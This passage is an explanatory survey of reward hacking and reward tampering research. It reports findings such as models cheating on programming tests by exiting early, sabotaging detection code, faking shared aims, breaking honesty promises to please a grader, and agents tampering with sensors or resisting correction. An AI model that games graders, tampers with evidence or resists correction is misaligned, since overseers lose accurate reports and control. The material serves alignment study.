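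Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Measuring what people want at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for human judgment. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

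They used reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the score to about 1.16.

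Gao and colleagues formulated the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. They attribute much of the gap between proxy and gold scores to noise, but simple noise can't make the true value fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extreme cases, such as answers much longer than any the proxy was trained on.

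Later work has extended the result to other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

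The role of data was less clear, because Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating training as a choice among normally distributed values, much like the thousand plans above. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

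σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The safe amount of optimization therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% across this 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The experiments tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy or use human preferences.

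Training a policy with a more accurate judge does not always raise the peak rating the policy reaches before its rating falls. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating.

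The ratings use Elo, a chess system that turns pairwise comparisons into scores. One policy trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that step, a policy trained by the untrained version of the same judge scored 542. A policy trained by an immediate judge of the same size peaked at 961. The reasoning and immediate judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of story pairs, and a smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

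### Stopping early and using several judges

If the true reward peaks and then falls, a designer can stop training before the fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in small simulated environments. The rule prevented the fall in every case, but it stopped training so early that it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise the score reached at a given KL divergence.

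An ensemble of reward models can catch only errors that the models don't share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared ways of combining the models' scores. Taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement removed all visible over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, but averaging the scores did not when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) achieved similar results with fewer computing resources by using one model with three output layers.

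Fresh human labels can also replace an outdated proxy. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score rises by βd log k. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same for every new proxy, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### Staying where the proxy works

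Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a less demanding way than Skalse and colleagues. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

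In one traffic simulation, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds mean shorter journeys. A system that maximizes average speed has its cars block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Their main theorem guarantees a minimum improvement for any policy that stays within situations the base policy can reach:

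true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares how often the two policies encounter each situation. It is the new policy's frequency divided by the base policy's, averaged over the situations the new policy encounters, minus 1. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

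Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare events much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL divergence fell from 0.08 to 0.00015 as the exploited error grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in both cases, so the policy can't reduce the penalty by exploiting a rarer, larger error.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several simulations. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in the same situation, while their chi-squared penalty compares how often each policy ends up in each situation. The table gives true rewards, so higher is better.

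| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

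Insulin dosing shows why it matters whether we compare actions or situations. The proxy rewards saving money on insulin. Making each dose slightly smaller barely changes the actions, but it eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations, so only the choice between KL and chi-squared divergence matters, and the gain from it is small.

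These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward may choose a less effective strength. The pandemic row shows that a method can prevent reward hacking and still miss most of the possible improvement.

### How many wrong verdicts training tolerates

Much of the recent training of language models replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that marks each answer right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. Here the false-pass rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false-fail rate is the share of right answers that fail. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward is

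false-pass rate + J × (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate.

Training usually compares several answers to the same question, so the constant first term cancels and only the term multiplied by J remains. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

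*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with such errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the model learns if J is positive, though more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. In coding experiments with J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 with correct verdicts.

Some models can learn despite many random errors. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% after training with reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% using correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. How the errors are spread also matters. In one study, reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of answer groups had little effect, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

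*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately in training on programming tasks. These are some of the peak scores on unit tests, out of 1:

| False-fail rate | 5% false passes | 30% false passes | 50% false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The differences between most cells are too small to interpret, because the runs used a single random seed. In the bottom right cell, every verdict was a coin toss, yet the score reached 0.781. Much of every score in the table must therefore come from something other than the verdicts, perhaps what the model could already do, which makes the tolerance look greater than it is.

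The equation for J no longer applies when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn to exploit. In controlled arithmetic tasks that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Errors in a fixed pattern do less damage if the model can't exploit them. Wrong reference answers drawn from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

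Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. To reduce false fails, one method sends only the rejected answers to a small second verifier, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. To counter triggers, researchers fine-tuned a judge on symbols that had fooled it. This cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses, but a new search still found symbols that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

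Occasionally using a perfectly reliable verifier also helped in the arithmetic experiments. Using it at every tenth training step was enough to turn a lasting plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

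## What training on a flawed signal teaches a model

A faulty verifier that passes any answer containing the word "python" can teach a model to write that word. The model may have learned only this trick, which becomes useless once the verifier is fixed, or it may also have learned a general habit of working out what its *grader* accepts and supplying that. The training may also have no lasting effect. A grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, such as a verifier, a reward model or a test suite.

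We often can't distinguish these cases by looking at behaviour in training. Suppose three robots have learned different things in a kitchen with one camera above the counter, and the householder then changes the cameras.

| What the robot learned | One camera above the counter | Second camera in the cupboard | Both cameras off |
|---|---|---|---|
| To put plates in the cupboard | Hides the plates | Hides the plates | Hides the plates |
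| To please whichever cameras are on | Hides the plates | Loads the dishwasher | Perhaps does nothing |
| To get the dishes washed | Loads the dishwasher | Loads the dishwasher | Loads the dishwasher |

The second camera exposes the robot with the cupboard trick. It also makes the robot whose goal is to satisfy the cameras behave exactly like the one whose goal is to get the dishes washed, so a householder who tested them only with this arrangement would trust both.

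Researchers at Meta found a trick of this kind while building a benchmark in which agents use a simulated smartphone to send messages, edit calendars and order cabs. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes their verifier, which uses a language model to judge free text. A model in training learned to fill its messages with convoluted text that this judge accepted, so the researchers added a check for such text. The finished verifier compares every action that changes something with a reference list, and it requires an exact match for fields such as ID numbers. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of its passes were right, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. The added check removed the reward for this trick, but it could not show whether the model had also learned to look for others.

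*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test, or changing a score field the designers had left exposed. Some of these shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. In some cases the model's ordinary performance score stayed the same or rose while the shortcut became more common, so a designer who watched only that score would have missed it.

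### From cheating on tests to sabotage

The best-known evidence that such learning can spread comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, for example by giving it documents that described the cheats. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. One of the cheats makes a program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests never run.

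The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs.

Ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversations, only partly helped. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

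One remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that the added line changes what cheating means. A model that cheats when people want the task done properly is deceiving them, and the reward strengthens whatever disposition led it to do so, whereas a model that cheats after being told it may is following its instructions.

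This has a practical limit, because designers can permit cheating only where they already suspect it is possible. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still produce unwanted generalization. The experiment itself also made cheating unusually likely, since the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and picked environments where they would work. It shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

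### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that cheats might have picked up a bad character, or it might be doing whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a way to measure the second possibility. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. So the test is to change that belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

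The researchers used further training to change the model's belief about what the grader wants. Stating this in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, a model decided to follow the users' preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that. For the training, the researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, set in a world where the belief is true. The documents state what the grader prefers but never show an AI system acting on it, since the model might otherwise imitate what it reads.

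Their first attempt failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law, and it adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users could shift towards the grader's preference because it infers that users want what the grader rewards.

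To remove this ambiguity, Højmark and colleagues put two parties in conflict. In one version of the documents, the grader prefers a feature and the users prefer its opposite. In the other version, the preferences are swapped. They train one copy of the model on each version and compare how often the feature appears:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the feature) − logit(rate when the users want it)

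The logit of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It allows a fair comparison between common and rare features, because a rate of 98% can rise by only two percentage points. A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader.

They first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

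They then examined *checkpoints* of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Checkpoints are copies saved at different stages of a single training run, and this run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The features were matters of taste in code, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership, and over an invented European law. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

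In a higher-stakes test, the model promises a supervisor to be honest, then finds it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other version reverses this.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
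|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column, calculated from the two rates, is e raised to the power of the gap. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behavior. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty almost ended the lying, but this is encouraging only if the grader does reward honesty.

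Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for a version given reward-hacking training.

These results apply to the tasks tested and to checkpoints that OpenAI never released. The strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't exclude the possibility that some feature of the documents favoured one party. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a small project for a training course, and a null result on a different model doesn't contradict the o3 findings, but it is evidence that training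 on verifiable rewards need not produce a reward-seeker.

### Why a trait spreads in training

If some runs produce reward-seekers and others don't, it would help to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. A trait can be anything that some of a model's outputs have and others lack, such as flattery or reasoning about the grader. The framework treats the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as quantities that researchers can measure.

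A standard equation for competing strategies describes the simplest such pressure. If a share p of a model's attempts have the trait, then in one small step of training

change in p ≈ η × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a model passes 30% of its tasks honestly and 80% when it uses a trick. The difference in reward is 0.5 whatever the value of p, but p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when the model uses the trick in 1% of attempts and 0.25 when it does so in half of them. The trick therefore spreads 25 times as fast once it is common. If the model never tries it, p is zero and the trick can't spread at all, however well it would pay. By describing the cheats in advance, the researchers at Anthropic had made sure that p would not be zero.

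The framework from van der Weij and colleagues, who wrote the Apollo paper, also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An example with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose a trick becomes habitual after 500 attempts in the one environment where it works. Working out what the grader rewards takes 10,000 attempts to become habitual, but attempts in every environment count towards it. The designer has enough computation for 20,000 attempts.

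| Environments | Attempts in each | Tricks become habitual after | General habit forms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 5,000 attempts in total | 10,000, if there is still reward to gain |
| 100 | 200 | Never, within the budget | 10,000 attempts in total |

With ten environments, the model learns a trick for each one before the general habit can form, and the habit then adds little. With 100, it doesn't get enough practice at any one trick. The two strategies are equally strong at 20 environments. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

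Variety is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong thing, since a robot trained in many kitchens won't learn to always go to the door on the left. Variety can still help if the prediction is right, because arithmetic also carries over between environments, and so does finding out what the user wants and doing it. If the grader were always right, an honest model that served users and a reward-seeker that served the grader would earn the same reward, and training would favour neither. The grader's errors give the reward-seeker an advantage. It can collect reward from false passes that the honest model passes up, and it can avoid false fails by adjusting its work to suit the grader, while the honest model is penalised for good work.

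The o3 results fit this account but don't test it, because the checkpoints come from different stages of one run and not from runs that differed only in variety.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how strongly an update reinforces what the model has just done, and the model need not see the number. If the kitchen robot hides the plates and receives a reward, the update makes hiding more likely, but it does not in itself make the robot want reward. The robot could come to seek reward if thoughts about reward had guided the action, but it could equally come to want bare counters.

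Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI systems on human feedback, warned in November 2026 that training for high scores teaches models to game their grading. His warning conflicts with Turner's argument less than it seems to. It can hold even if a model doesn't value reward for its own sake, and Turner's argument allows that training on bad rewards can produce bad behaviour. The two differ in what a designer should expect from a model that has earned high scores for a long time. Turner's argument suggests a model with a collection of habits that were rewarded in the past, while Christiano's warning suggests one that has become skilled at working out what graders reward.

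Several findings favour Turner's picture. The early o3 checkpoint had already had some reward training, yet its behaviour depended only weakly on what it believed about the grader, and Olmo 3 showed no effect. Anthropic's experiment with instructions supports the picture more directly. The model cheated and collected the reward whether or not the instructions allowed cheating, but its conduct elsewhere differed greatly between the two cases. This difference makes sense if reward strengthens whatever the model thought it was doing at the time. If reward simply became the goal, one line of instructions should not have mattered so much.

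The late o3 checkpoint is the strongest evidence for Christiano's concern. Its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, even when its reasoning acknowledged that its developers wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The false claims of complete reviews that Smyth and colleagues counted are weaker evidence, because an agent could learn to write reports that look complete without considering who grades them.

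Even the late checkpoint doesn't show that reward had become a final goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding further modification. Their test can't distinguish between the two, which would behave alike while a grader was present but might behave differently once the grader had no more power over them.

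A model can succeed in training without pursuing exactly reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a model that wants a high number in the log files that record its rewards during training. Training does not reinforce this motive if the model edits the log without changing the reward itself. But if the model's best option is to pass the tests, the logged number and the real reward rise together, and training reinforces the motive just as it would reinforce a desire for reward. A model that has so far only passed tests may therefore start to tamper with records once it is able to.

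The difference matters most to a designer when a model misbehaves and has to be retrained. Penalising a bad habit in enough situations should weaken it, but a reward-seeker may learn only that this grader now penalises the behaviour. In earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

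## Goals about the world when the agent can alter the evidence

So far the kitchen robot has hidden dirty plates from the camera by moving them. It could also leave them in place and tape a photograph of a bare counter over the lens. If the formal objective is "the camera shows no dirty dish", the photograph satisfies it. Because the objective is only about the camera's image, the estimator is correct to report success, and a better classifier would not help.

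### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem using an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a rule that turns the real observation into the one it receives. Ring and Orseau asked how four agents modeled on AIXI would use the box. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations and needs too much computation for any computer to run.

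| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined on its observations, as soon as possible | Fakes the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
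| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids constant use, because the box would hide what it has yet to learn |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ its average reward if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

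P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 and 91% if it earns 0.9. The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If loading the dishwasher takes 60 steps and making a convincing series of fake pictures takes 10, the agent will use the box even if P is only one in a quadrillion.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs. The behaviour resembles *wireheading*, a term from experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres directly.

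Access to their own reward can also disrupt learning in small agents. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that solved a task in all 20 training runs with the help of a learned reward. When the researchers added an action that tampered with this reward, the agents solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. The action disrupted their learning even though they did not end up taking it constantly. In the last tenth of training, they took it on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from random choice.

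### Counting dishes instead of pictures

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining the goal on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent first learns a model that explains its history h of actions and observations. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × U(h, z), over every possible history z of the model's hidden states.

For the robot, U can be the number of clean dishes. Suppose ten dirty dishes are on the counter, and the dishwasher usually leaves one dirty.

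| Plan | Dishes that don't look dirty on camera | Predicted number of clean dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Run the dishwasher and put the dishes back | 9 | 9 |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 10 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes the camera reading uses the photograph, while a robot that maximizes the predicted number of clean dishes runs the dishwasher.

This works only if the model accounts for the robot's own actions. In the earlier example of belief states, a picture of a bare counter raised the robot's estimate that the dishes were done from 60% to 77%. If the robot has just taped up such a picture, it will see a bare counter wherever the dishes are, so Bayes' rule leaves the estimate at 60%. A model that left out this action would still raise the estimate to 77%.

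The robot also has a reason to keep the lens clear. If it can see which dish came out dirty, it can wash that dish again and reach ten. Hibbard proved a similar result for a small example, in which an agent earns utility by matching a hidden variable and the world departs from its usual sequence 1% of the time. The agent does not block its observations, because its guesses would become less accurate. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not have this reason to keep observing. Hibbard supports the general claim with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

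Defining a goal on states of the world does not by itself prevent an agent from being rewarded for deluding itself. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent's delusion is part of the state of the world, so a badly chosen utility function could reward it. For example, a utility function that counts the clean dishes in a picture is also defined on the state of the world.

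The model must also be accurate. Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That may be true of random errors, but a planner tends to find the errors that favour its goal, as the robot's goal selector did.

### Pointing to the right variable

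To use Hibbard's repair, a designer has to connect "clean dishes" to something in the model the robot has learned. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and having it look for a matching structure in its model. He acknowledges that the specification may match nothing, or more than one variable.

Having two variables that match the labels is dangerous because the robot may pursue the wrong one. Suppose its model has one variable for whether a dish is clean and another for whether it would look clean on camera. If the two agree in every labelled example, the examples cannot show which one the designer meant. If the robot picks the second, it will again tape up the photograph.

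In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that this difficulty affects human values in general. People care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than the raw signals from their eyes. They also want those things to be real, so a householder wants clean dishes, not just the belief that they are clean. But "clean" is a variable in the householder's model of the world, and the robot's model may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

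Wentworth gives the extreme case of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Convincing this person that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy the wish, but if there are no ghosts, an AI has nothing else to bring about. An AI that adopts the person's model of the world may make poor predictions, but the person's goal may be undefined in the AI's own model.

Asking people to rank pictures of possible outcomes does not solve the problem, because they can judge only what they notice in the pictures. Asking them to rank the AI's actions requires them to predict the consequences. Wentworth still expects some concepts to carry over between minds that view the world very differently. For example, examining one tree reveals something about other trees, so even an alien could find the concept of a tree useful.

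Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such a translation is guaranteed. They considered two models that make the same predictions about a set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. In both models, the hidden variables account for everything the observations have in common. They proved that a variable in one model can always be computed from the other's hidden variables if and only if each observation alone determines that variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because it can be determined from any large chunk of the gas. An approximate version of the theorem covers variables that nearly meet the condition.

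In the kitchen, the guarantee might cover the temperature of the wash if every dish came out equally hot, but it doesn't cover the location of the plates if only the cupboard camera reveals it. The guarantee therefore leaves out facts that only one sensor reveals, which are the easiest for a tampering robot to hide.

### When the model changes

Even a correct match may not last, because the robot continues to learn. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, since an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

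His solution is to translate the states of each model into states of the other. A program searches for the pair of translations that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and the readings of sensors. The agent then values each new state according to the old states it translates into.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs was:

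| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent therefore still goes to the right end. This goal was easy to translate because the sensors detect both ends. If the goal had been to stand at place 3 in the old model, the same translation would give new place 3 a value of about 0.5 and new place 4 a value of 1, so the agent would go to place 4. That is right if the designer meant "next to the right end" but wrong if the designer meant "third from the left". The designer's meaning can't be determined from the old model, because both descriptions fit place 3 there.

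A robot that learns about bacteria would similarly have to decide whether a spotless plate covered in them counts as clean. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

### Which designs have a reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as rewriting the program that computes the score, from tampering with its input, such as taping a photograph over a camera's lens.

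In their analysis, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. They draw actions, states and rewards as points in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from an action, through that thing, to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. A path shows only that an incentive is possible.

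The main example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, but the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
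| Uses its current reward function and allows for the effect of later changes on its behaviour | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores the effect of later changes | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |

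The agent in the second row has no incentive to raise its reward artificially, but it resists correction because correction would stop it from collecting rocks. The agent in the last row has an incentive to accept correction, as in an assistance game. However, it might go too far to obtain information, for instance by forcibly interrogating the user. It also needs a good model of how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants.

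Everitt and colleagues find that Hibbard's repair for input tampering works under certain conditions. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task. Retraining can violate the first condition. Suppose the robot's model stores 90% confidence that a dish is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and after an update stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability that the dish is clean will reward dirty dishes.

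### Asking the model what it knows

A designer might train a model to report its beliefs, instead of decoding them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan, and the AI chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Such a plan may protect the diamond, or it may let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place.

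To forecast the faked picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases they fully understand, hoping the reporter will also answer honestly in harder ones.

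Training could produce two very different reporters that give these answers. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. In simple cases the two agree, so training cannot distinguish them. When a plan is too complicated for people to follow, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the training cases sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

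More cameras would make tampering harder, but a sufficiently capable planner might still fake the footage from all of them. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, even an unlikely one.

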